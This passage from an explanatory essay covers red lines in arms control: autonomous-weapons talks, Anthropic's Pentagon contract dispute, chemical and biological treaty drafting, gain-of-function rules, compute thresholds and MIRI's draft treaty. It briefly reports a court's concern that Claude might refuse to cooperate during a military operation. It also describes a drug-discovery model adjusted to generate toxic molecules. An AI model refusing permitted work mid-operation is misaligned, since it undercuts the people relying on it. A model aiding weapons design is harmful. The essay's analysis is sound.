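| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | Banned | Restricted | Allowed |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks the target | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |
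| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | Banned | Restricted, if predictable enough | Allowed |
| Loitering munition that hunts for people | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Software that suggests targets for a person to approve | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |

The ban on targeting people is the most promising part of the proposal as a red line. It depends on what the weapon is designed to target, which is easier to settle than how much control is meaningful, and it leaves the defensive guns legal. The mine ban is a precedent, since an anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon. The UN human rights office also warns that without a prohibition, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

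One objection is that existing law is enough. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC replies that commanders will struggle to follow these rules if they cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do. This reply is persuasive for a weapon that searches a town for targets, but much less so for a gun that fires at missiles over open water.

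The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to defend as a red line because predictability is a matter of degree. The same munition may behave reliably in a desert and badly in a city, and AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. Negotiators would have to agree on a test and an acceptable rate of error. Even the ban on targeting people has an unclear boundary, since a munition that targets trucks will kill the drivers. An army might also change the munition's software so that it targets people.

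For the same reason, a violation would be hard to prove. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and A News notes that public information often fails to establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Armies also have a strong motive to cheat, because a drone that can finish an attack alone still works when an enemy jams the radio link it would otherwise need for approval.

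### The Geneva talks and the November 2026 mandate

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties instructed a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations record. The last phrase let states that opposed a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one.

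The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported the same day that the two countries' opposition had put that outcome in doubt. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft at a meeting in Geneva. They removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified military targets before a strike. This requirement was close to the strictest rule in the table and would have applied to the targeting software that the Red Cross proposal does not cover.

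The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Supporters of a treaty wanted it to authorise negotiations on a binding protocol, with a one-year deadline. Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate.

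The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

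This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than a list of its elements. But the consensus rule remains and the instrument's legal status is still undecided, so a single government can still prevent a treaty at the end of the two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

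More than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a treaty within a year, RBC-Ukraine reported. Russia led the opposition. The United States also opposed a binding treaty, though its delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that week. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a statement everyone could accept. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* says that Washington suggested a five-year timetable and that France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

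Reports conflict about the positions of some of the other military powers. Antena 3 writes that European and NATO states, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among those that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Some of these governments may be willing to accept a protocol that they would not propose, but the reports don't explain the discrepancy.

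States that want a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as they did over mines and later over cluster munitions. They appear to have enough support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that governments can conclude such a treaty in 15 months. The treaty would be clearer than anything Russia will accept. But if the countries building the weapons stayed out, its members would face the problem that led Finland and the Baltic states to abandon the mine ban.

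### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army can also try to limit how it is used by writing restrictions into the contract. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened.

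American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it, so it had no technical means of detecting or stopping a breach.

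In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

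On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal category that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in March.

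The department mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling a critical system while keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes the military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

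Courts have ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the statute behind one designation covers sabotage by an adversary, and that there was no evidence of any. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law behind that designation does not require hostile intent, and that it was reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*,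 2026).

Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the contract, and the lawsuit continues. A spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Winning in California could not have saved the contract, because Judge Lin confirmed that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

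A supplier's line is therefore only as strong as the customer's need for that supplier. It might hold if every leading developer insisted on the same terms, although Hegseth's threat suggests that a government could use the law to compel them. Even then, a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model would have few ways to find out except to ask. One of the department's complaints was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. The court record traces this complaint to one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

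## Writing a prohibition when the same thing has peaceful uses

Chlorine killed soldiers at Ypres, and it also disinfects drinking water. A laboratory that studies how a virus spreads may create one that spreads more easily. AI models raise the same difficulty because their knowledge of chemistry can help one person find a drug and another find a poison.

A drafter who wants to forbid harmful uses and allow peaceful ones can prohibit a purpose, prohibit listed items, or require independent review of defined kinds of work. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits by purpose and also uses lists. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on purpose alone, and US policy on risky pathogen research has combined lists with review since 2012.

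### Prohibiting a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is an ingredient used at any stage of making one.

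Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Most bans describe the forbidden thing and leave everything else legal. This one treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, of which there are four kinds:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as a rocket fuel that happens to be toxic;
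- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Convention does not define a "chemical weapons purpose", so any purpose outside the four permitted ones counts as one. If an army's chemists invent a new poison for use in war, they have made a chemical weapon, even if no negotiator had ever heard of the substance. Meanwhile, manufacturers can keep using chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, all of which armies used as weapons in the First World War. The wording also prevents the evasions of 1915, because it covers gas released from either a shell or a cylinder. A state cannot evade the ban by storing the parts of a weapon separately, because each part is legally a weapon.

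The drawback is that a breach depends on intent, so one tank of chlorine can be legal while an identical tank is banned. The phrase about types and quantities lets outsiders treat a stockpile as some evidence of intent. If a government holds several tonnes of a nerve agent and says they are for medical research, outsiders can reject the claim because no medical research needs that much. The test is much weaker for a chemical that industry uses by the tonne. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, but they were investigating past attacks, and before those attacks a stock of chlorine would have looked like any other.

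Governments can also stretch a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating drug into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years over whether the exception for law enforcement covered such drugs. In 2021 the Convention's members voted that it did not cover their use as an aerosol.

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972, such as those built from synthetic DNA. Its second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents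 for hostile purposes.

Intent is harder to establish for microbes than for chemicals. The quantity held is weak evidence of intent, because a laboratory can grow a few frozen cells into a vatful within days. "Protective" work often means growing the agent that an enemy might use, to test a vaccine against it. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, and the treaty has neither a list of agents nor inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member, partly inside institutes that claimed to do civilian work.

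### Prohibiting what is on a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists, called schedules, each divided into toxic chemicals and precursors. They determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, but the OPCW stresses that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use, according to inspection guidance from the UK government (2016). Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

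The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets exact limits on quantity. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine has nothing to declare. Above that amount it needs its government's approval, and it may not make more than 10 kilograms a year. Each country may also run one small plant under separate rules, and a country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals may never exceed one tonne. A Schedule 2 site becomes open to inspection when a plant there handles more than a tonne a year of most of the listed toxic chemicals, or more than 10 kilograms of the most dangerous ones.

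A company can apply these rules by checking whether a substance is listed and weighing how much of it it has. The company doesn't have to guess how a regulator will judge its motives, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove them. But a list covers only what its drafters knew about and agreed to include.

The Novichok nerve agents show how long that can take. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Any member could have proposed listing them once the Convention entered into force in 1997, but none did until after March 2018, when someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed one set of additions to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed another.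 Members approved changes on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), and these took effect the following June.

The first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules since the treaty began added three families of chemicals and one single chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions included Novichoks, which were listed 22 years after the treaty began, following an attempted murder with one. Diplomats took twenty months after the attack to agree on the change, although hardly anyone stood to lose by it. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* reports that Australia's safeguards office consulted industry and government and found no current or past interest in making the chemicals there. Adding a chemical with commercial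 uses would probably take longer.

Using a Novichok to kill someone was already a breach of the treaty in 2018, because murder is not a permitted purpose. But Novichoks were not yet listed in the treaty's schedules, so no one had a duty under the schedules to declare them. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains that the 2019 decision brought the agents under the treaty's requirements for declaration and verification. Chlorine is still not on any schedule, and only the general purpose criterion makes it illegal as a weapon.

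Drafters can make a list cover more by naming families of chemicals. A single entry in Schedule 1 may describe a common chemical core and a range of groups that can attach to it, which covers many molecules that nobody has made. But a chemist who knows the limits of the definition can still work with chemicals just outside them.

### Requiring review of defined kinds of work

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it, such as engineering bacteria to produce insulin, is harmless. US officials have spent more than a decade trying to define the small part that could cause a disaster.

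The US government's 2012 policy on dual-use research combined a list of agents with a list of results. Federally funded work needed review if it used any of fifteen dangerous agents and toxins and researchers expected one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The policy didn't cover work on other agents, including the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, however alarming the result.

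In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. This wording left out every other pathogen and included useful work that few people feared. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder, later allowed several projects to resume, including attempts to breed or adapt mice for testing MERS treatments.

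New guidance in 2017 replaced the named viruses with a description of the dangerous product. Reviewers were to examine work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Such a pathogen was probably able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was probably highly virulent, and resulted from deliberate or accidental enhancement. Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, and disease surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. Only a handful of projects ever reached the reviewers.

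Whether the 2017 rules covered an experiment depended on predicting its result. NIH had funded experiments with bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and judged that the rules didn't cover them, because nobody had shown that these viruses infected people. One altered virus then made laboratory mice sicker than the original had. In a 2021 letter to Congress, NIH called this result unexpected and added that the viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. Whether or not NIH's judgement was reasonable, a rule that applies only when scientists expect a dangerous result will miss experiments that produce one unexpectedly.

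A 2024 policy was meant to combine the earlier approaches. It had a longer list of agents and nine worrying results, plus a separate category for pandemic pathogens that applied regardless of the organism researchers started with. An ability to evade existing immunity also counted as an enhancement. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

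The order prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Its definition reused the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but dropped the list of agents. It therefore covered work with any infectious agent or toxin if the work sought or achieved one of the effects and could have significant consequences for society. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026.

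*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven effects and adds work with "a substantial risk of achieving" them, so a project can qualify even if nobody intends the result. It divides research with biological agents into three groups. Work that meets the definition gets no federal money. Work that could "potentially" meet it goes to an independent body, which makes a recommendation to the funding agency. "Potentially" excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. All other work can proceed, unless separate rules on research abroad apply.

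*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on consequences. The broader wording covers things that do not exist yet. A footnote expressly includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. But one of the seven effects is altering the range of hosts that a microbe can infect, which biologists do for many ordinary reasons. The policy therefore relies mostly on one phrase, "significant negative societal consequences", to separate dangerous projects from routine ones. Its examples of such consequences include an uncontrolled outbreak that strains the health system with a surge in hospital admissions, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

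Scientists could once check a project against a list of fifteen names, but now they must judge whether it meets a definition based on its possible consequences and attest to their answer in writing. Failure to recognise and report dangerous work can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding, so some scientists will probably send harmless projects for review or abandon them. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) argued that officials should say what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

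The policy is worded as a red line, stating that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says that the benefits of work towards medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm. A red line is supposed to rule out that kind of judgement. The policy is also mainly a condition on federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping such research in every American laboratory would take new legislation.

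Purely computational research is also exempt, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but the restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. The policy also directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

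### One sentence about AI, drafted three ways

Campaigners for red lines want to prohibit "AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Read literally, this would ban search engines and chemistry tutors, because they help people make many things, including weapons. A developer could also read it as banning only systems built for that purpose, and no commercial laboratory would admit to making one. The three drafting methods narrow the wording in different ways.

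In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), an OPCW working group of fifteen experts found that software can now propose new molecules and plan how to make them, which used to depend heavily on a chemist's experience. Some suppliers of this software barely check who their users are, and anyone can run the open-source tools on their own computer. In one widely cited study, researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still need the ingredients, equipment and skill to make it, though the working group expects automated laboratories that customers control remotely to weaken some of these barriers.

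**A prohibition by purpose**, modelled on the general purpose criterion, might bar anyone from developing, supplying or using an AI system to make such weapons, and require a system's abilities to be consistent with its peaceful purpose. This would prohibit a weapons programme from training its own model and a terrorist from using anyone's model. It would also cover poisons that no one has thought of yet. The researchers who adjusted the drug-discovery model would not violate it, because they did so to expose a danger.

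In practice, this draft draws a line on uses, and it would not clearly prohibit a general-purpose model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer's purpose is peaceful, and the hostile purpose belongs to a user whom the developer may never identify. The rule about types and quantities doesn't help much either. Explaining how to make sarin doesn't fit the purpose of a model sold for designing crop sprays, but almost any ability fits the purpose of a model meant to answer questions about everything. Quantity is hard to apply because one copy of a model can serve a single user or millions.

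Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already promise never to assist anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity, which includes lending them software. A new red line against such assistance would add little for chemical weapons, except perhaps a direct duty on companies.

The list-based draft would name the forbidden help, such as instructions for producing any chemical on Schedule 1 or any of a set of named pathogens. Developers could build filters for these requests, and testers could check whether the filters work. Of the three drafts, this one would be the easiest to enforce consistently.

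A prohibition based on a list would miss anything not on it. The working group estimates that thousands of chemicals related to known weapons may be about as lethal but fall outside the current controls. An AI system would comply even if it helped a user find one of these chemicals, or a route that avoids listed ingredients. It would also comply if it solved a series of ordinary laboratory problems for someone who never named the product. Diplomats needed twenty months to agree on four entries, and software can propose new candidates much faster.

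The list would also prohibit some legitimate work. The working group recommends that the OPCW itself explore AI tools for mapping chemicals closely related to known agents and finding ways to make them from unlisted ingredients, so that inspectors can prepare. A flat ban on AI help with these tasks would stop this work, along with some research into antidotes. An exception for defensive work would make the ban depend on purpose again, and somebody would have to judge who qualified.

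Under a prohibition by review, a developer would have to submit any model that might give substantial help with these weapons to an independent body before releasing it or using it internally. The rule would prohibit dangerous models, require examination of doubtful ones and leave the rest alone, as in the 2026 research policy. The working group discusses a milder version, in which suppliers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, screen requests and verify users' identities before giving access to advanced functions.

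Of these drafts, only the one requiring review would cover a capable model at a well-meaning company before anyone misuses it. But it has the same problems as gain-of-function policy. Someone has to predict which models need examining, and developers have been surprised by what their models can do. The rule would depend on the phrase "substantial help" as much as gain-of-function policy now depends on "significant negative societal consequences", unless developers' own thresholds or trials with human volunteers could make it more precise. A weapons programme would not submit its model, and a developer abroad might not have to. Once a model is available to download, refusing approval later cannot recall the copies.

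The working group's list of warning signs for misuse combines the methods in a way that drafters could copy. It includes requests about listed or highly toxic chemicals "without legitimate purpose" and rapid work on new ingredients with no clear commercial or research justification. It also includes repeated high-risk queries and attempts to hide the user's identity, which a supplier can observe without knowing the user's purpose. These signs give an outsider some evidence of intent in the use of software, much as types and quantities do for chemicals. They work only where a supplier can see the requests, so they don't help with a model running on someone's own machine.

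No international body is ready to apply any of these drafts either. The working group says the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and recommends that the organisation keep a list of suppliers, warn them about the risks and contribute to standards. To prohibit capable models, governments would have to decide whether a model's benefits could ever count in its favour, and give some authority the power to refuse a release.

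## Drawing the line at a number

People can disagree about what a phrase such as "substantial help" means, so negotiators often cap a measurable quantity that rises with the danger they fear, such as the tonnage of a battleship or the yield of a bomb. Numerical caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

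A quantity is a good proxy for a danger if it tracks the danger closely, other parties can measure it, and the drawbacks of evading the limit outweigh the benefits. Numerical limits also lack the advantage of a focal point, an obvious place to draw the line. Nobody can tell 150 kilotons from 160 without instruments, so the parties need measurements accurate enough to settle close cases.

### Warships, explosions, missiles and plutonium

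The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a 16-inch calibre. It also set a total tonnage for each of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and named the ships they had to scrap. These numbers tracked fighting power fairly well, since a larger ship could carry thicker armour and a larger gun could usually fire a heavier shell further.

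Navies soon exploited the numbers. The treaty capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons but not how many a country could build, so navies competed to build cruisers of almost 10,000 tons. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards a country's total, and in 1929 Japan began building a small one, the *Ryūjō*. A new treaty closed that gap in 1930. Some countries cheated, which was possible because foreigners could not weigh a ship. Britain discovered that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit when the ship came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The limits on battleships still lasted more than a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

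In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They wanted to make it harder to develop larger warheads, but no weapon becomes more dangerous at exactly that yield. American scientists had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves. The magnitude *m* of the waves depends on the yield *Y* roughly as *m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *a* depends on the rock. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted the waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the Americans had calibrated their formula.

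A small error in *a* makes a large difference to the estimated yield. Suppose the two sites differed by 0.35 magnitude units, a typical estimate from the 1980s. An analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the government had not corrected enough for the rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site with a cable buried near the bomb. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after the two leaders signed it.

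The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water caused much less trouble. An explosion in the air can be detected by its flash and fallout, whatever its yield. Disputes arose mainly over the treaty's rule on underground tests, which did involve a matter of degree. It allowed these tests only if they did not spread radioactive debris abroad, and some leaked debris.

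A missile can fly further with a lighter load, so limits on missiles have to account for both range and payload. Since 1987, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting countries, have been especially reluctant to sell missiles that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. Exporters have to consider what range and payload a buyer could get by trading one for the other, as well as the missile's advertised performance. India and Russia gave their BrahMos missile an official range of 290 kilometres, then announced longer-range versions after India joined the regime in 2016.

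After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. By early 2003 Iraq had declared that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq argued that the test missiles had exceeded the limit because they were lighter than the finished weapon would be. UN experts concluded that the design broke the limit, and inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. The numerical limit still left room for dispute over what load to assume when measuring a missile's range.

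The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity" to plan inspections. This is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, including what they would lose in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the 1990s, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers needed much less and that the agency should divide its figures by about eight, but the agency did not do so. Measurement is also difficult at large plants. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

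### American limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a limit on AI computing is the US export limit on fast computers. The United States worried that foreign governments would use these machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. From the early 1990s, officials measured a computer's performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence to export anything above a set figure. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes to this limit in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. From 1996 the figure depended on the destination. The table shows the limits for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

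| Date of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, for exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500, for exports generally |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New metric: 0.75 weighted teraflops |

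The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had little choice but to raise it if they wanted trade to continue. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules exporters would have needed a licence to send many of them to an office in Beijing. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

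In practice, officials raised the limit to match what the market already offered, although the military danger had not fallen. Congress had required the president to justify each increase by considering the military uses of the computers it would free from control, as well as their availability abroad. Its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that two presidential reports that year had covered only some military uses and had not explained how those uses would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the limit under the new metric did not fully meet the law's requirements.

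Speed was also only a rough measure of danger. Engineers had designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. To simulate a nuclear explosion, a country needs secret data from past tests as well as a fast computer. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls.

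The easiest way round the limit was to link machines that each fell below it. In 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000. Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". But experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without manufacturers' software, staff had to do much of the work by hand.

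Some buyers evaded the rules more directly. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia later agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre.

By early 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had called for an end to MTOPS. President Clinton supported ending the controls, but a 1998 defence law required him to keep them. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure everyone understood was better than none.

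The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government replaced MTOPS. The metric counted simple operations that cheap chips could perform in bulk for video and sound, which could make a computer look twice as powerful for scientific work as it was. It also did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which are better at some important military calculations. The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplied a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and any other processor's by 0.3, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and an ordinary one above 2.5. The new limit took into account the clusters that China had already built. Regulators have since raised it several times.

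In *H200*, an essay against current controls on AI chips, Lewis cites the MTOPS limits as a warning that buyers will combine weaker chips, regulators will have to keep changing the limit, and China will build its own industry. The history supports his first two points but is weaker evidence for the third, because China had other reasons to want a chip industry. The GAO reports also don't show how much time the limits gained by making military computing slower and more expensive.

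### The compute thresholds

A compute threshold counts the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas MTOPS measured the speed of one machine. In principle, this closes the loophole that defeated the export limits, because a training run of 10^25 operations has the same total even if the developer splits it across a thousand small clusters.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which triggers extra duties for its developer. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order is no longer in force. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

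The AI Diffusion rule, an export regulation from the last days of the Biden administration, also placed the frontier at 10^26, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53, which uses the same figure, remains law. None of these instruments forbids training a model above the threshold.

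MIRI's draft agreement would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. It is based on the belief that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, would probably lead to human extinction, and it calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be free of oversight. The coalition's technical body could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

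Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they did not expect models trained at that scale with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to stop people using them. It does ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, which would prevent large modifications.

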